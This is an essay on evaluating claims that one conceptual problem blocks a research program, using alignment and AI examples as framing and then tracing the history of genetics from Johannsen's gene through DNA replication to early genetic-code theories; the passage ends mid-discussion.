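# How to judge the claim that one conceptual problem blocks a whole research program

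## What a bottleneck claim says

A research program is a sustained body of work that shares a goal, basic assumptions and methods. A bottleneck claim is an argument that such a program cannot reach its goal until somebody solves one particular problem. Geneticists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all made such claims about their own programs. These claims matter in practice because anyone who believes one has a reason to drop other work or stop funding it.

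John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, discussed expert systems, programs intended to embody an expert's knowledge and ability in one domain, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983). He thought they lacked the common sense that nearly every human has. He wrote that people understood common-sense facts and methods only very partially, and that "extending this understanding is the key problem facing artificial intelligence". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted this passage at the head of *CYC*, their plan for a very large base of everyday knowledge. John Wentworth made a similar claim in *The Plan* (2023) about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He wrote that "alignment is bottlenecked on understanding abstraction", which means, roughly, knowing which features of the world very different minds will all come to use as concepts.

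The two sentences differ in strength. A "key problem" may only be the most important one on a list, whereas "bottlenecked" implies that the rest has to wait. Both are also compressed. Unpacked, a full bottleneck claim contains six statements, and each can be true while the others are false:

1. The problem is real, and does not come from a confused way of posing the question.
2. Every route to the goal passes through it.
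3. It is the only problem of which that is true.
4. It is conceptual: the field lacks an idea, or holds a mistaken one.
5. Solving it would free the rest of the program to move.
6. People can attack it now, with the knowledge and tools they have.

Few people who make such claims would endorse all six statements, but audiences tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. For example, a critic shows that current systems fail at something, which supports the claim that the problem is real, and the audience concludes that nothing else is worth doing. Someone who gives each statement an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together about a 26 percent chance. The statements aren't independent in practice, so this figure only illustrates how quickly a conjunction loses probability.

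### Routes to the goal

The most important part of a bottleneck claim is that every route to the goal passes through the problem. Suppose researchers see three routes from what they know now to their goal. The letters stand for problems they would have to solve along the way.

```
Route 1:   present knowledge --> A --> X --> goal
Route 2:   present knowledge --> B --> X --> goal
Route 3:   present knowledge --> C --> D --> goal
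```

X blocks the whole program only if deleting it from the graph leaves no path to the goal. Here Route 3 remains, so X blocks two plans but not the program, however hard X is and however many people are stuck on it. If Route 3 also ran through X, deleting X would leave no path, and the whole program would depend on it.

Wentworth calls problems like X robust bottlenecks, meaning subproblems that block many different plans for reaching the same goal. The definition is deliberately weaker than "blocks every plan". In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he advised people in poorly understood fields to look for these bottlenecks. He reasons inductively that if X blocks most of the routes people have thought of, it will probably block the routes they haven't thought of, including the one the field eventually takes.

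The strength of that inference depends on how the routes were chosen. Three plans from people who share a background assumption are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to three. Wentworth suggests checking whether researchers who started from other agendas drift towards the same problem over time. That is better evidence, though researchers who read one another can also converge on a problem because it is fashionable.

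Wentworth addresses routes like Route 3 in his 2025 update of *The Plan*. He grants that abstraction does not seem to be a bottleneck for half a dozen popular approaches to alignment, but says that those approaches are doomed for other reasons. His claim therefore covers only the plans that he considers viable. This is legitimate, but it makes the statement about all routes only as strong as the separate case against each route that avoids X, and work on X cannot strengthen that case. Other people do consider such a route open. Bumpers, a plan published in 2025 on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, rests on the premise that a definitive solution could easily take many years and that developers can "muddle through" without deep understanding and still make a good outcome likely.

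A drawing with arrows also doesn't show how long each route takes. In a field with a deadline, a route that exists can still be too slow to be useful. "Nobody can get there without X" is therefore a different claim from "nobody can get there soon without X", and the two need different evidence.

### Whether the rest would move

A program can have several problems that it must solve whichever route it takes. If X and Y are both such problems, solving X is necessary but has no visible effect until someone solves Y too. Wentworth does not say that abstraction is the only such problem. *The Plan* lists further problems to take up after the theorem he hopes for, including corrigibility, an AI system's acceptance of correction from its operators.

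The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks and other large technologies, used the term "reverse salient" for a part that has fallen behind the others and holds them back. The term originally described a dent in a military front. His standard example is the lamp filament, because the rest of the lighting system could not develop until Thomas Edison had a durable one. In a 1985 interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes explained that he found "bottleneck" too rigid and too simple for a line that advances, falls back and is irregular along its length. He added that a reverse salient has to be behind something, so nobody can find one by examining a single component through a microscope. Similarly, someone who says that a field lacks a theory of X should be able to say what has moved ahead of the theory and is held back without it.

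Fixing one weak point in a front can also create another. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the ship's compass as an example. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors and lights. These improvements created magnetic fields that threw the compass off. Better guns then made the fault serious, because the effect of a small heading error grows with the range of the shot. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which takes its direction from the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism. Hughes concluded that deliberate improvements in some parts of a system often cause unintended faults in others. If this carries over to research, solving the named problem will often reveal the next one, and "the rest would follow" is the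 least secure of the six statements. However, Hughes was writing about machines, and the analogy with ideas has to be tested against the historical cases.

### Whether anyone can attack it now

A problem can be real and central even if researchers have no way to make progress on it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn distinguishes puzzles from problems in general. A puzzle is a problem that researchers can assume has a solution because they share a framework, which he calls a paradigm. The most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles in this sense. Kuhn compares such problems to a jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two different boxes, which ingenuity cannot solve if the pieces do not belong together.

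A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members have no shared framework of concepts, methods or standards of progress. People in such fields readily make bottleneck claims, because almost all of them can sense that something basic is missing. But they can't be confident that the problem they name is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and rival schools will name different problems.

Researchers can then make a direct attack on the supposed barrier or do incremental science, which works on tractable questions, measurements and tools whose results accumulate whether or not they address the barrier. Kuhn gives a reason not to treat incremental science as mere waiting. Routine research under a paradigm does not look for novelty, yet it repeatedly uncovers unexpected phenomena, some of which force a change of concepts.

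A robust bottleneck need not be conceptual, and even where it is, the first useful work may be experimental. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials, when the available theories did not work and no one knew which assumption was wrong. In that position, he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, found ways to visualise fields and charge densities, and tracked down the variables behind every odd result. Nearly all of that is building instruments and taking measurements.

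### Kinds of barrier

A conceptual barrier is a missing or mistaken idea. A data barrier exists when nobody has collected the needed facts, and an instrument barrier when nobody can yet measure or make what is needed. A computing barrier exists when people know what calculation they want but have no machine that can finish it. Lack of money can cause any of these.

One way to tell whether a barrier was conceptual is to imagine sending the researchers a few pages of explanation from the future. The barrier was conceptual if they could then have made progress, rather than agreeing with the explanation and remaining stuck.

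Medicine before germ theory comes close to a purely conceptual bottleneck. A machine-learning doctoral student and self-described amateur in economic history discussed several such episodes in answering the forum question *What do paradigm shifts look like?*. Physicians had the cowpox vaccine some 75 years before germ theory. They also found several preventives for scurvy, then forgot many of them because no one understood why they worked. Steam power depended less on theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine needed some knowledge of vacuums and atmospheric pressure, but it came more than a century before the science of thermodynamics, and engines improved enormously in the meantime. High-pressure engines had to wait for better metallurgy, more precise boring and the end of a James Watt patent that blocked them. Knowing thermodynamics earlier would not have made the boring more precise. Sadi Carnot,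 who founded the theory, modelled it on existing engines.

People who agree on the problem can still disagree about what kind of problem it is. McCarthy wrote of the lack of common sense as a matter of extending our understanding. Lenat and colleagues proposed to spend a decade entering facts and rules, along with methods for reasoning over them. They saw the problem largely as a shortage of data and labour, which called for a different budget and different staff than a conceptual problem would.

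A "conceptual" problem can be a flaw in an existing theory or the lack of a needed idea. *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), by the philosopher Larry Laudan, divides scientific problems into empirical ones, which are questions about the things a science studies, and conceptual ones, which are difficulties with the theories themselves, such as an internal contradiction, a vague central term or a clash with another well-supported theory. A field can lack an idea without having a conceptual problem in Laudan's sense, because it may have no theory developed enough to contradict itself. Anyone who calls a barrier conceptual should say which kind they mean, because the evidence differs. A contradiction can be shown on paper, but people infer a missing idea from repeated failure, which has many other causes.

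Some of those causes lie outside science. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had one consolidated system and cheaper power. The obstacle in London was a series of Acts of Parliament, from 1882 onwards, that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local government. Hughes points out that a historian who looked only at the technology would search for a fault in British generators or physics and find none.

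### Verdicts

Judging a past bottleneck claim requires knowing how its proponents stated both the problem and the goal at the time, because both tend to drift. The philosopher Imre Lakatos explained why in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up and auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to protect the core. He called a programme degenerating when the adjustments only accommodate facts already found and predict nothing new. Defenders can protect a bottleneck claim in the same way. When a field reaches the goal without solving the problem, they can answer that this was never the true goal, or that somebody must have solved the problem without noticing. The answer is sometimes right, but it deserves belief only if it leads to a further prediction that could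 fail.

With problem and goal held fixed, five verdicts are possible.

| Verdict | The named problem | The goal |
|---|---|---|
| Named correctly | Solved, in roughly the form people expected | The field advanced towards it because of the solution |
| Right problem, wrong kind of solution expected | Solved, in a form its proponents had not looked for | The field advanced towards it because of the solution |
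| Bypassed | Still unsolved | Reached by another route |
| Dissolved | Rested on a mistaken assumption, so there was nothing to solve as posed | The field advanced once people dropped the assumption |
| Undecided | Open, or in dispute | Not reached, or people dispute whether it has been |

The gyrocompass is a clear bypass. It gave inventors the true heading they wanted without making the magnetic compass less sensitive to iron and electric currents. Kuhn's mixed jigsaw would be a case of dissolution, once somebody noticed that the pieces came from two boxes. An engineer who tried to fix London's fragmented electricity supply with a better transformer would have identified the right problem but sought the wrong kind of solution.

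The hardest distinction to make is between solving the problem in an unexpected way and bypassing it. A workable test is whether researchers can answer the original question after the field has succeeded. They have solved the problem if they can, however odd the answer looks, and bypassed it if they still can't but no longer mind.

Even when a bottleneck was "named correctly", we can't conclude from the fact that solving X opened a route that every other route was closed. Researchers who have reached their goal through X seldom go back to find out whether C and D would also have worked.

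## Genetics before the structure of DNA, 1909 to 1953

For more than forty years, geneticists studied the gene without knowing what it was made of or how cells copied it. They still learned to predict how traits would combine in offspring, worked out the order of genes along chromosomes and caused new mutations with X-rays. Some came to think that how genes were copied was the deepest problem in their field, and a few physicists hoped that the physics they knew would be unable to explain it. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed a structure for DNA that suggested how genes could be copied through ordinary chemistry.

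### Units without a substance

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909. *100 years of the theory of the gene* (Liu, 2026) reports that he shortened it from "pangen", an earlier name for a hypothetical particle of heredity. Johannsen wanted the word without the theory behind it, and in a translation quoted in *Queer Genes*, he called "gene" "completely free from any hypothesis". He said it expressed only the evident fact that something in the egg and sperm specifies many of an organism's characteristics, separately and independently.

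Critics told Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies at Columbia University, that a hypothesis which named no chemical substance was mere symbolism and had no future. Morgan (1917) answered in *The Theory of the Gene* with the example of Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed yellow, round peas with green, wrinkled ones, the second generation contained all four combinations of colour and shape in the ratio 9:3:3:1. This can be explained by assuming that each plant carries a pair of elements for colour and another for shape, that it passes on one of each pair at random, and that the two pairs do not affect each other. Three quarters of the second generation should then be yellow and three quarters round, so nine sixteenths should be both. The calculation works whatever the elements are. Morgan argued that geneticists could predict new combinations "on a purely mathematical basis" even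 if they assumed nothing more about genes, and that this alone justified the hypothesis.

He also saw how the method could go wrong, since anyone free to invent another gene for each awkward result can explain anything. He therefore required the same kind of evidence for a new gene as for the old ones. His colleague Calvin Bridges found an unexpectedly pale eye colour among the descendants of one cross, isolated it, and showed by further breeding that a specific gene caused it. The gene had gone unnoticed in the stock because it had no visible effect on normal red eyes.

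Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, took the method furthest. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but paired chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, which separates some of these genes. The farther apart two genes lie, the more often an exchange occurs between them. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, Sturtevant realised in 1911 that he could treat these frequencies as distances along a single line, and he spent most of that night working on the idea.

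Sturtevant published his results in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913). Each of his percentages gives the share of offspring in which two traits had recombined. Three of these percentages are enough to put three genes in order.

| Pair of traits | Recombinant offspring |
|---|---|
| White eyes and vermilion eyes | 29.7% |
| Vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 3.0% |
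| White eyes and miniature wings | 33.7% |

The largest figure is for white and miniature, so those two genes should lie at the ends, with vermilion between them. The two shorter distances then add up to 32.7, close to the 33.7 that Sturtevant measured. The other orders fit worse. If miniature lay in the middle, white and vermilion would recombine in 36.7 percent of offspring, and if white lay in the middle, vermilion and miniature would be far apart.

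A fourth gene, for yellow body, recombined with white in 1.0 percent of cases and with vermilion in 32.2 percent, so it lies close to white, on the side away from vermilion. A fifth, for rudimentary wings, lies at the other end, 26.9 units beyond vermilion. Adding the short distances puts yellow and rudimentary 57.6 units apart, but Sturtevant counted only 37.6 percent recombinants. He attributed the shortfall to double exchanges. If chromosomes swap segments twice between two genes, the original combination returns and the breeder counts no exchange. Measuring a long distance directly therefore underestimates it, so a good map has to be built by adding short distances.

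Maps of this kind turned out to be very accurate. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) compared early map positions on the fly's X chromosome with the same genes' positions in the DNA. The two sets of positions fit a straight line with an r² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Sturtevant also showed from breeding results alone that stretches of chromosome sometimes get reversed. Microscopists saw such inversions only later, according to the Nobel Prize site's essay *Thomas H. Morgan*.

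Morgan believed that genes were physical things on chromosomes, partly because fruit flies have four pairs of chromosomes and four groups of linked genes. But he never made the science depend on this belief. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine* (1934), he said that geneticists had not agreed whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference at the level of their experiments.

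The theory gained this independence by covering only how genes are passed on. It did not explain how a gene produces a white eye, and Morgan said so. He could only speculate about development. UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History* quotes a passage of the lecture in which he imagined different "batteries of genes" becoming active one after another as the embryo grows. The theory also did not explain how a cell copies a gene.

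### The copying problem

Hermann Muller, another member of Morgan's group, thought this last gap mattered most. *Variation Due to Change in the Individual Gene* (Muller, 1922) starts from the observation that a gene somehow turns the material around it into another gene of the same kind. This is odd, because a complicated substance would need a remarkable chemical coincidence to produce exactly itself. It is odder still that when an accident alters a gene, the altered gene copies the alteration. If self-copying depended on a lucky fit between one structure and one set of reactions, a random change should usually destroy it. Muller concluded that copying must depend on some general feature of construction that all genes share, which lets each gene reproduce whatever specific structure it has. He called the nature of this feature "the most fundamental question of genetics". He added that any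 material with this property would evolve, since its copying errors would accumulate and compete.

He proposed several approaches. One was to study how matching chromosomes attract each other, since he suspected that the same force assembled new genes, much as a growing crystal draws in molecules like its own. He thought the most promising was to measure how different conditions change the rate of mutation. He also discussed bacteriophages, or phages, which were newly discovered agents that dissolve bacteria, multiply as they do so and can change heritably. If these were genes, he wrote, researchers could perhaps "grind genes in a mortar and cook them in a beaker". He hoped that geneticists would also become bacteriologists, chemists and physicists. In a 1936 lecture, *Physics in the Attack on the Fundamental Problems of Genetics*, he said that geneticists could not analyse the gene's peculiar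 properties any further by themselves, and he asked physicists and chemists to volunteer their help.

Haber (2023), in *101 years ago*, generously credits Muller with predicting that knowledge of the hereditary material would come from bacteria and phages rather than fruit flies. But Muller listed phages under "other possibilities", said it would be very rash to call them genes, and gave most of the paper to chromosomes and mutation. He described the problem much better than he ranked the methods. He also did not make a full bottleneck claim, because he never suggested that other work in genetics should wait.

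The physicist Max Delbrück did take up the problem. He began to study phages in the late 1930s, and he, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey formed the core of what was later called the phage group. In *A Physicist Looks at Biology*, Delbrück (1949) suspected that the "key problem" of biology was how living matter records and perpetuates its experience. He took the history of the atom as his model for solving it. Around 1913, physicists knew that atoms contained electrons and a nucleus, and they could prove that such a system would not behave as atoms do if it obeyed classical mechanics. They had to invent new concepts to resolve that paradox.

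Delbrück, following Niels Bohr, thought that biology might produce a paradox like those in quantum physics. Measuring the position of every atom in a living cell would disturb the cell, so it might be impossible to describe the cell completely in atomic terms while also observing it alive. Replication might then need its own laws. He conceded that no clear paradox had yet appeared, and advised biologists to study the cell on its own terms "without fear of contradicting molecular physics".

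Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, came to a similar hope in *What Is Life?* (1944) by considering the gene's stability. A gene contains so few atoms that thermal motion should disorder it, yet the Habsburg family had passed on its characteristic lip for centuries. He saw no alternative to a molecular explanation. He argued that the gene had to be what he called an aperiodic crystal, a solid built from a few kinds of unit in a non-repeating order, which could serve as a code. He used Morse code to show how much a few symbols can express. This account was close to the truth, but he also thought that living matter was likely to involve "other laws of physics" as yet unknown.

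Nobody found such laws. Stent (1966), a member of the phage group, concluded in *Waiting for the Paradox* that the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between molecules, seemed to be all that heredity involved. He also thought that the false hope had been useful, because the prospect of new physics drew physicists into biology. Delbrück's own lecture supports Stent on this point, since he named Bohr's idea there as the prime motive for "at least one physicist".

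Most chemists expected genes to turn out to be proteins. Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA. Proteins were known to do the cell's chemical work as enzymes, whereas DNA seemed so simple that many people took it for a scaffold (Mattick and Amaral, 2022, *RNA, the Epicenter of Genetic Information*). Proteins have some twenty kinds of building block and DNA has only four. A physicist recalled in *Europhysics News* (1986) that this difference convinced chemists that the specificity of genes must come from protein.

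Four bases are enough to carry genetic information if they can come in any order. A chain of 100 units, each of four possible kinds, can have 4¹⁰⁰ different orders, or about 10⁶⁰. The obstacle was a belief, associated with the chemist Phoebus Levene, that DNA contained its four bases in equal amounts and perhaps as one block repeated over and over. Such a repeating chain would carry almost no information, however long it was. Given that false premise, it was reasonable to guess that genes were made of protein. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I* recounts that the biologist E. B. Wilson had already identified the hereditary substance with chromatin, the DNA-bearing material of the nucleus, in the 1890s, so the guess was also a step backwards in one respect.

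### From a bacterial extract to the double helix

The strongest early evidence that genes are made of DNA came from research on pneumonia. In 1928 the British bacteriologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with live, harmless pneumococci of a rough-looking type and heat-killed pneumococci of a virulent, smooth type. The mice died, and Griffith recovered living smooth bacteria from them. Something in the dead cells had changed the live ones, and their descendants kept the change.

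Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, spent years purifying the transforming substance. They extracted it from type III smooth bacteria and applied it to a rough strain derived from type II. The rough cells became type III, which showed that they had not merely recovered their old type II coats. The purified material had a nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio between 1.58 and 1.75, and the expected ratio for DNA is 1.69. It could transform cells even when diluted to one part in 600 million. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA left its activity intact, while preparations that break down DNA destroyed it.

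The three published these results in 1944 and said that the active substance appeared to be DNA, but that a trace of something else might be responsible. Their colleague Alfred Mirsky pressed this objection, arguing that the tests could miss one or two percent of protein. To anyone who thought DNA was a repetitive molecule, a trace of protein was the more plausible explanation. In his 1949 lecture, Delbrück suggested that enzymes might be the best material for studying replication and did not mention DNA.

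Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia, disproved the belief that DNA contains equal amounts of its four bases, which had been the reason for thinking it monotonous. From the late 1940s he separated the bases by paper chromatography, in which different substances travel different distances along a damp sheet of paper, and measured each by how much ultraviolet light it absorbed. The ratio of adenine to guanine was about 1.6 in human DNA and about 0.4 in DNA from avian tuberculosis bacteria. So the composition of DNA differed between species, as a genetic material's should. Yet in every species the ratios of adenine to thymine and of guanine to cytosine stayed near 1. Chargaff reported this regularity in 1950 and left open whether it was an accident.

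In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase asked which part of a phage carries its heredity. The only serious candidates were protein and nucleic acid, which make up a phage in roughly equal parts, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück (2024). Protein contains sulphur but almost no phosphorus, and DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur. Hershey and Chase therefore grew one batch of phage with radioactive sulphur and another with radioactive phosphorus. They let each batch attach to bacteria, used a kitchen blender to shear off whatever remained outside the cells, and spun the bacteria down in a centrifuge.

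Blending removed 75 to 80 percent of the sulphur, which labelled the protein, but only 21 to 35 percent of the phosphorus, which labelled the DNA. The stripped bacteria still produced phage, and the new phage contained at least 30 percent of the parental phosphorus and less than 1 percent of the parental sulphur. The separation was cruder than Avery's, since a fifth or more of the protein label stayed with the cells, but the result persuaded more people. By then Chargaff had published his ratios, and the phage group was already studying the same question in the same organism.

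None of this showed how DNA could be copied, which required knowing its structure. William Astbury's laboratory in Leeds had taken the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids in the 1930s. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, describes how Astbury noticed, from a good measurement, that the units of a nucleic acid chain had almost the same spacing as those of a protein chain, and wrongly speculated that this fit explained how genes duplicate.

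At King's College London, Maurice Wilkins and Raymond Gosling obtained much sharper photographs. Rosalind Franklin, who joined the college in 1951, showed that DNA takes two forms depending on how wet the fibre is. A photograph of the wet form that she and Gosling made in 1952 has the cross-shaped pattern typical of a helix. The photograph implied a spacing of 0.34 nanometres between bases and a full turn every 3.4 nanometres, or ten bases per turn. Franklin also had good reasons to place the phosphates on the outside. Wilkins showed the photograph to Watson early in 1953 without her knowledge. Crick saw her measurements of the dry form in a report to the Medical Research Council and inferred from their symmetry that the molecule had two chains running in opposite directions.

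Watson and Crick, in Cambridge, built models to fit these facts. Their earlier attempt, with three chains and the phosphates inside, had failed, and Linus Pauling published a similar incorrect model in 1953. Watson next tried pairing each base with another of its own kind. That failed too, partly because the textbooks he used had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong positions, as the chemist Jerry Donohue pointed out. With the hydrogen atoms in the right places, adenine bonded to thymine and guanine to cytosine. Both pairs had the same width, so they could follow one another in any order inside a regular helix. The pairing also explained Chargaff's ratios, since every adenine on one chain has a thymine opposite it on the other.

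### Why pairing answered Muller's question

If adenine (A) always sits opposite thymine (T), and guanine (G) opposite cytosine (C), each chain determines the other completely. When the two separate, each can collect the partners its bases require:

```
Original:            A T G C C A
                     T A C G G T

After separation     old  A T G C C A      new  A T G C C A
and rebuilding:      new  T A C G G T      old  T A C G G T
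```

Muller had asked what general feature of a gene lets it copy whatever structure it has, including a damaged one. The pairing rule is such a feature, because it applies to one base at a time and does not depend on the sequence. Suppose a G once picks up a T by mistake. When the two chains separate, the chain with G takes a C, but the chain with T takes an A. One descendant then has an A–T pair where its ancestor had a G–C pair, and the cell copies the new pair as reliably as it copied the old one. Watson and Crick suggested that such mistakes happen when a base briefly takes an unusual chemical form.

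Muller's one mistake was to expect a gene to attract material like itself. A base actually attracts its complement, and copying that complement reproduces the original. Liu notes that J. B. S. Haldane had proposed complementary copying as a possible mechanism before anyone had identified a molecule that copies this way.

The model did not show whether cells copy DNA in this way. Two chains wound around each other are hard to separate, and Delbrück doubted that they could simply unwind. In 1954 he proposed that the chains broke and rejoined during copying, which would scatter the old material through both new molecules. To tell these possibilities apart, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for fourteen generations on heavy nitrogen, which made its DNA denser than normal, and then moved it to ordinary nitrogen. At intervals they took samples and spun the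 DNA in a caesium chloride solution, where molecules settle at the level that matches their density.

| How copying works | DNA after one generation | DNA after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each old chain stays whole and gains a new partner | All of intermediate density | Half intermediate, half light |
| The old double helix stays together and an all-new one forms | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
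| Old material scatters through every chain | All of intermediate density | A single band, closer to light |

In 1958 Meselson and Stahl reported one intermediate band after one generation, then equal amounts of intermediate and light DNA after two. Only the model in the first row predicts both results. The experiment tracked the old material and did not show bases pairing, but its results could easily have contradicted the model.

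In his 1949 lecture, Delbrück discussed tracing phage reproduction with labelled atoms and said he could not see how such experiments would give a clue to the mechanism of replication. He was partly right, because the idea for the mechanism came from the structure of DNA. But experiments with labelled atoms did much to direct attention to DNA in 1952, and in 1958 they decided between the proposed copying schemes.

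### An obstacle that nobody had named

While people argued about the gene, bacteriologists believed that bacteria only divide in two and never recombine their genes. This would have made crosses like Mendel's or Sturtevant's impossible, so the belief kept the most convenient organisms out of genetics. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed in 1946 that some bacteria do recombine.

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum used two strains of *E. coli*, each unable to make certain nutrients that the other could make. Neither strain could grow on a medium without those nutrients. After the two had grown together, about one cell in ten million could, because it had combined the working genes of both. Each strain had more than one defect, so a cell was very unlikely to have repaired itself by mutation.

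Forty years later, Lederberg and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman examined the episode in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986). They call a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, would have understood it, and could have appreciated what it implied. They trace the delay to some sensible decisions. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn argued that bacteria have fixed forms, and classed them all as Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", which built a claim about how they reproduce into their name. In 1881 Robert Koch introduced a simple way to grow pure cultures. This made bacteriology reliable, but it also led bacteriologists to dismiss any variation they saw as contamination. Medical bacteriologists cared about disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose crosses they could observe. Even Martinus Beijerinck, who rejected much of the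 dogma and knew the work on plant hybrids, accepted that bacteria only divide.

Zuckerman and Lederberg say the experiment became feasible in 1908, when another researcher used drug resistance to mark bacterial strains. That implies a delay of 38 years, which is probably an overestimate. The 1908 researcher worked on a different organism and got a negative result. By Zuckerman and Lederberg's own figures, the 1946 technique detects recombination in only about 5 percent of *E. coli* strains, so a well-designed attempt in 1908 would most likely have failed and strengthened the dogma. Lederberg was also judging the timing of his own discovery. The claim that hardly anyone looked is better supported.

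Lederberg had unusual reasons to look for genetic recombination in bacteria. He heard about Avery's work from Mirsky, its critic, and it made him ask how bacterial genes pass from cell to cell. As a medical student, he did not need a safe thesis project, and Tatum had enough other work in hand to risk a project that would probably fail. Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory in March 1946, and they had recombinants in early May.

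The belief about bacteria fits the definition of a conceptual barrier, since the instruments were adequate and a mistaken idea prevented progress. But nobody listed the question among the great problems, because bacteriologists regarded it as settled. People who ask researchers what their field is stuck on will hear about problems like Muller's but not ones like this.

### Which parts of the claim held up

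The copying problem was real, and Muller identified it correctly. In 1922 he described the missing property precisely enough that readers could check the 1953 structure of DNA against his description. Delbrück and Schrödinger also identified the problem, but they were wrong about what kind of solution it would have.

Whether genetics had to solve the problem of how genes are copied depends on the goal. Geneticists could predict inheritance and map chromosomes without solving it. Delbrück himself described genetics as an exact science that never had to refer to how genes produce characters. The biologist Ernst Mayr later made the general point, in a passage that Olby quotes, that scientists can usefully study higher levels of a system long before they understand the units below. If the goal was a physical explanation of heredity, the claim that geneticists had to solve the copying problem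 is true but uninformative, because copying is a large part of what such an explanation has to explain.

That second route had other problems besides copying. The double helix did not show how DNA specifies protein, which took more than another decade to work out. It also didn't settle what a gene is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people were still disputing the concept after the human genome was sequenced, and some proposed abandoning it.

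The barrier was only partly conceptual. A few pages of explanation in 1936 would have turned chemists from protein to DNA and saved years. But Haldane's idea of complementary copying made little progress without a molecule to apply it to, and building models without good measurements produced incorrect three-chained structures. Researchers lacked much of the data they needed, and some of it required new tools, such as the kind of paper chromatography Chargaff used, which dates from 1944.

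Solving the structure of DNA did allow the field to advance, and this is the best-supported part of the claim. Stent wrote that by 1961 researchers more or less understood how phage DNA replicates and directs the making of proteins. He attributed the pace partly to a sudden rise in government support, so the structure was not the only cause. In his Nobel lecture of 1969, Delbrück called it a marvel that the machinery "can in fact be worked out".

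Researchers could do little to attack the problem when Muller named it in 1922. Studying chromosome attraction never revealed how genes copy themselves. Muller's work on mutation didn't explain copying either, though it won him a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Phages, which he mentioned last, proved to be the best of his suggestions. But Hershey and Chase could not have done their phage experiment in 1922, because it used artificial radioactive isotopes, which nobody made until 1934.

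## Theory and experiment on the genetic code, 1953 to 1966

The double helix explained how cells could copy DNA but not how DNA specifies proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids and DNA is a chain of bases, so many biologists supposed that the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids. Finding out which bases stand for which amino acid became known as the coding problem. It was much better defined than Muller's question about copying, because biologists knew which bases and amino acids they had to match. Theorists worked on it for eight years without establishing any of the matches. Two biochemists found the first one in 1961 by adding an artificial nucleic acid to a bacterial extract, and by 1966 biologists had completed the table of matches.

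Deciding which amino acids the code had to specify took some judgement. Crick (1963), in *On the Genetic Code*, recalled that he and Watson drew up the accepted list of twenty in the summer of 1953, in response to a letter from the cosmologist George Gamow. Single bases could specify only 4 amino acids, and pairs of bases only 16. Triplets give 64 possibilities, 44 more than needed, and much of the theoretical work went into explaining the excess.

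### Gamow's diamonds

In *Possible relation between deoxyribonucleic acid and protein structures*, Gamow (1954) proposed that amino acids fit directly into the double helix. As Fry (2022) explains in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, Gamow imagined diamond-shaped hollows between the bases, each with a shape that suits one amino acid. A hollow has a base at each of its four corners. Two of these are partners in a base pair, so either one determines the other, and three bases fix the whole shape. There are two kinds of pair (A–T and G–C) and ten ways to choose the other two bases if their order does not matter, which gives twenty shapes.

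Neighbouring hollows share bases, so this code overlaps. In the stretch ACCG, for example, ACC specifies one amino acid and CCG the next. Solomon Golomb, a mathematician who worked on the problem, explained in *Genetic Coding* (Golomb, 1962) why overlap was attractive. A cell reading non-overlapping triplets will read a different message if it starts at the wrong base, but in an overlapping code every base begins a triplet, so the cell cannot make this mistake.

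Crick criticised the model in a 1955 note. An amino acid in a protein chain takes up about as much length as one base pair, but Gamow's hollows needed two. The model also gave a chain and its reverse the same code. Worse, it allowed only certain amino acids to be neighbours, and the few protein sequences Frederick Sanger had determined did not fit this restriction.

Rejecting one overlapping code did not rule out the others, since anyone could assign the triplets differently, but Sydney Brenner found a way to reject them all at once. In any overlapping triplet code, four bases specify two neighbouring amino acids, and four bases can be arranged in only 256 ways (4⁴). Twenty amino acids can form 400 neighbouring pairs (20 × 20), so at least 144 pairs would be impossible. In a 1994 interview for Web of Stories, Brenner recalled that too few sequences were known to check whether all 400 occur.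 He therefore began with a statistical argument that the known pairs looked like a sample from the full set.

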